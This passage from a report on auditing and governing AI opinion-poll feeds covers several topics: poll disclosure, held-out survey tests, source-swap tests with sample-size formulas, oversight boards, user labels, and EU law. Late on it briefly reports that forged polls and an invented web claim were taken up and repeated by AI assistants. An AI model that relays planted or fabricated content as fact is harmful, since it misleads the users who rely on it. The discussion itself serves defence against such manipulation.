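Disclosure exposes lazy frauds, such as Median Strategies, but not careful ones, such as Wedgewood. It also does not reveal altered answers, bogus respondents who passed the pollster's checks, or polls that a sponsor never released. AAPOR says that it does not judge the quality of the methods. Every two years, its reviewers check two of a member's reports for the required items. One recurring fault, according to AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative Update*, is failing to state whom a sample misses. For example, a list of addresses might cover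 only 97% of adults.

The main benefit is that a forger has to make specific claims that an outsider can check. For example, if a poll names its sample supplier, the curator can call that supplier. The twelve items don't include the individual answers, so the rules in step 1 ask for them separately.

The Roper Center, the world's largest archive of opinion surveys, has long required disclosure as a condition of entry. Weldon describes its plan to require more disclosure and give each new submission a transparency score. An opinion feed could adopt the entry requirement, but it should be more careful with the scores, because a forger who invents every document could receive a perfect one.

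### 3. Test the answers against a survey the model has never seen

A feed chosen under good rules can still leave the model with a wrong picture of the public. The best test is to compare the model's answers with the results of a probability survey that is not in the feed.

Keeping a survey out of a model's training data is harder than blocking one website, because news stories repeat the results and a later model may train on them. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's estimates with a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*. They could not rule out that the model had seen summaries of the results, because the survey came out in March 2023 and the model's training text ran to October 2023. An auditor can avoid this problem by questioning the model while the interviews are still going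 on and leaving its answers with a third party until the results come out. This requires a survey organisation willing to share its questionnaire early. If none is willing, the auditor can buy a few questions on a random-sample panel.

Gong and colleagues also compared two ways of questioning the model, using 84 policy questions and 20 groups defined by race, gender and ideology. In one, the model answered each question twenty times while posing as a member of the group. In the other, it estimated what percentage of the group would choose each option. The estimates were closer to the human answers in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group, partly because the simulated respondents agreed with each other far too much. The model is old and had no documents to retrieve, and the survey draws on an opt-in panel, so the study is a guide to technique and not a test of any feed.

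Suppose a survey of 1,500 adults finds 30% against a policy, 18% neutral and 52% in favour, while the model estimates 25%, 15% and 60%. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13. The survey's margin of error on the 52% is about ±2.5 points, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain the model's 8-point overstatement.

The auditor should publish the error on every question, because averages can hide a slant on one subject. If the model is 5.2 points too favourable on five questions about assisted dying and exactly right on 95 others, its average error is only 0.26 points. For the same reason, the curator shouldn't choose the questions.

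It also helps to run the test with the feed switched off. If the model does just as well, the feed adds nothing on those questions.

The survey has to be better than the polls in the feed, or at least wrong in different ways. If both miss distrustful people, the model will appear accurate on questions about trust when it isn't. Each survey can also be used for only one test, because it is no longer an independent check once the curator has adjusted the feed to match it.

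### 4. Change the sources and ask again

Two competent curators won't build identical feeds. If the model's answers differ a lot between the two feeds, users are getting the curator's judgement mixed in with the public's opinion.

To measure this, the auditor changes only the sources and keeps the model, its instructions and the questions the same. The second set must be one a reasonable person would defend. It could come from another team applying the same published rules, or from changing one rule, such as accepting polls from the past 12 months instead of 24. Someone other than the curator should build it, since a curator who wants a good result could pick a near-copy of the first set.

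The test needs enough questions. Suppose that the auditor classes each answer as supporting a proposition or not, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a given change in the share of supportive answers, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If each version gets its own random selection of questions, the number needed per version is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which reflects the chosen false-alarm rate and power. For a change from 45% to 55%, this gives 7.85 × 0.495 / 0.01 = 389, or about 400 questions per version.

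Putting the same questions to both versions is much cheaper, because differences between the questions no longer add noise. The number of questions is then roughly

*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − *c*²) / *c*²

where *c* is the net change and *d* is the share of questions whose answers switch in either direction. If 15% switch to supportive and 5% switch away from it, then *c* is 0.10, *d* is 0.20, and about 150 questions are enough. If 30% switch in total for the same net change, it takes about 230. A trial run with 50 questions would give a rough idea of *d*.

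These figures assume that the questions are unrelated. *Factual Yet One-Sided* had five questions on each topic, and a new set of sources will probably shift the answers to all five in the same direction. If the changes within a topic have a correlation of 0.3, the auditor needs 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as many questions, or 330 instead of 150. Asking one question on each of 150 topics would avoid this increase.

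A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, so the auditor should run the original feed twice. If 12% of answers switch between two identical runs, much of the 20% that switched with new sources would have switched anyway. The net change of 10 points is still good evidence, because random switches should mostly cancel out. The auditor should do the runs on the same days and in the product that people use, because minor differences in set-up can change which outlets a model cites, as in Iceland.

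Many answers from an opinion feed should contain a percentage, and the auditor can measure how far it moves when the sources change. The formula becomes *n* = 7.85 × *s*²/*c*², where *s* is the standard deviation of the changes across questions and *c* is the average shift to detect. With *s* at 12 points, detecting an average shift of 3 points takes about 126 questions. The auditor should report the average size of the changes as well as their average direction. If half the figures rise by 10 points and half fall by 10, the average shift is zero even though the choice of sources matters.

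The results should also affect the answers users get. If one set of polls gives 61% and the other gives 66%, the model should report both figures, even if the average shift across all topics is small, because the user asked about only one topic.

### 5. Decide who decides

No matter how good the tests are, someone still has to decide questions such as whether "the public" includes non-citizens or whether a view held by 4% of people deserves a place in the answer.

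The developer usually makes these choices now. It knows how the system works, and it can remove a fake poll within the hour. But it answers to its owners, and the line that an xAI employee added to Grok's instructions shows that a small edit can change a product's sources.

An independent board would have less to gain from the answers. Meta has funded one since 2020, the Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on individual posts but can only advise on policy. In January 2025, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on speech, and the board later criticised it for announcing the changes hastily. A board for an opinion feed could have the same weakness if it could restore an excluded poll but couldn't stop the company from rewriting the rule that excluded it. It would work better if it could veto rule changes and its funding were fixed for several years.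 It could still be captured through appointments, since a board made up of established pollsters might find reasons to keep newcomers out.

A citizens' panel drawn by lot is harder to pack. No such panel seems to have chosen an AI system's sources. The best-known precedent in politics is Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, whose 99 randomly chosen members recommended changing the constitution's abortion ban before 66% of voters agreed to repeal it in 2018. After the assembly had finished its work on abortion, however, a recruiter for the polling company that found its members filled seven vacancies through personal contacts. Panels also suffer from nonresponse because many people decline to give up their weekends, and whoever writes the briefing papers can steer those who take part. A random panel of 12 has a 54% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the public, compared with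 0.6% for a panel of 100. A panel that meets a few times a year can decide whom the feed should represent, but it can't vet polls as they come out.

Letting users choose the population whose views they see would be safer than letting them choose the sources. Someone could ask for the views of Scottish adults or of people under 35, and the published rules would still determine which polls count. Since 2025, Google has let people in some countries pick outlets they want to see more often among the top stories in its search results. If an opinion feed offered a similar choice, users would tend to pick sources they agree with, and most would probably never open the settings.

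The most sensible arrangement is for the panel to decide whom the feed represents and how it treats small minorities, the board to approve the rules and appoint the auditor, and the developer to apply the rules and remove fakes. No one has tried this combination. It would be too expensive for a small operator, who could still publish rules and a log.

### Labels for users

The think tank IPPR wants clear, standardised "nutrition labels" for AI news, so that the public can see where answers come from and what shaped them. According to Tobitt, it also wants users to have a more active choice about the answers they get.

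A label that only listed sources would add little to the citations many assistants already provide. It would be more useful to show what the feed left out. For the question from Manchester, an invented label might read:

- **Polls used:** three, of British adults, May to September 2026
- **Range of support:** 61% to 68%
- **Polls left out:** two (one asked about pausing the bill, one did not publish its question)
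- **Large outlets missing:** BBC (blocks the crawler)
- **Largest owner's share of news documents:** 14%
- **Last change to the rules:** 3 August 2026

Most users won't read the whole label. It would mainly help journalists and researchers, who could collect thousands of labels and notice if one pollster was repeatedly left out, so it should also be machine-readable.

It is unknown whether labels help ordinary users. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* argues for such signals but does not test them, and it calls for a study of how they affect people's trust and willingness to check. A neat label could make people trust a bad feed more. The paper also recommends judging an answer's balance separately, since checks on single sources can't detect a missing side.

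### Legal duties in late 2026

The European Union's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019, available on EUR-Lex, comes close to requiring disclosure of source selection. It requires search engines to publish the main factors that determine their rankings, explain the factors' relative importance, and keep the description up to date. It defines a search engine as a service that can search "in principle, all websites" and return results in any format, which seems to fit ChatGPT's search function.

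The law is a poor fit for opinion feeds, though. It was written to protect businesses that sell through websites, so it requires nothing about political balance or missing polls. It has a rule for websites that pay to influence their ranking, but under a news licence the AI company pays the publisher. A model restricted to a closed list doesn't search all websites, so the most tightly curated feeds probably fall outside the law.

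The EU may repeal the regulation as part of a package meant to simplify its digital law, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, objects that the Digital Markets Act relies on the regulation to define search engines, so legislators would have to amend that act first. The member states' governments agreed their position on the package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported that they still had to negotiate with the other EU institutions.

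A second law, the EU's Digital Services Act, will soon matter more. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced that ChatGPT counts as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search has about 159 million. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service poses, including risks to elections. Search Engine Journal adds that OpenAI must undergo an independent audit at least once a year and give approved researchers access to data.

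Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, because the law names media pluralism as something that may be at risk. Researchers could then try to use their right of access to obtain records of pages ChatGPT retrieved but didn't cite, which would make the test in step 4 far more informative. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the same right to study Google's AI Overviews. It is less clear whether OpenAI's duties under the law cover answers ChatGPT gives without searching. None of these duties requires OpenAI to show users why it left a source out.

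Germany's State Media Treaty requires services that select and present other people's journalism to publish their main selection criteria and how they weight them. The regional media regulators, die medienanstalten, describe the treaty's aims as diversity, transparency and non-discrimination. It is less clear whether the treaty covers chatbots. Landesmedienanstalt Saarland's *KI im Mediensektor* (2026) reports that the regulators commissioned a legal opinion on how media law should classify services such as ChatGPT and Perplexity.

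### Whether disclosure helps manipulators

Publishing the rules for getting into a feed also shows propagandists how to get in. If the rules require a sample of 1,000 and a named supplier, a forger can invent both. The 2019 regulation allows for this risk by not requiring search engines to disclose their algorithms, or any information that would, with reasonable certainty, let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results.

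The danger is real, but secrecy has not prevented manipulation so far. The Icelandic researchers cite a journalist who put a made-up claim on a personal web page and saw well-known AI assistants repeat it as fact within a day. Wedgewood's invented polls also got into ChatGPT and Copilot, although there were no published rules to follow.

Publishing a rule helps cheats more when the rule is easy to satisfy. A site can easily add certain words or update more often, so publishing a rule that rewards either invites abuse. A rule that a sample supplier must confirm the interviews stays hard to satisfy after everyone has read it, because a forger needs either real interviews or a dishonest supplier. Curators should prefer to publish rules that stay hard to satisfy, and keep the fraud detectors private. For example, they can tell only the auditor the exact level of suspicious regularity that triggers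 an investigation.

For news rankings, where easily faked signals are hard to avoid, delayed disclosure is a reasonable compromise. The curator could publish the exact weights three months after they stop being used. That is too late to help most manipulators, but researchers could still work out which outlets the ranking had favoured.
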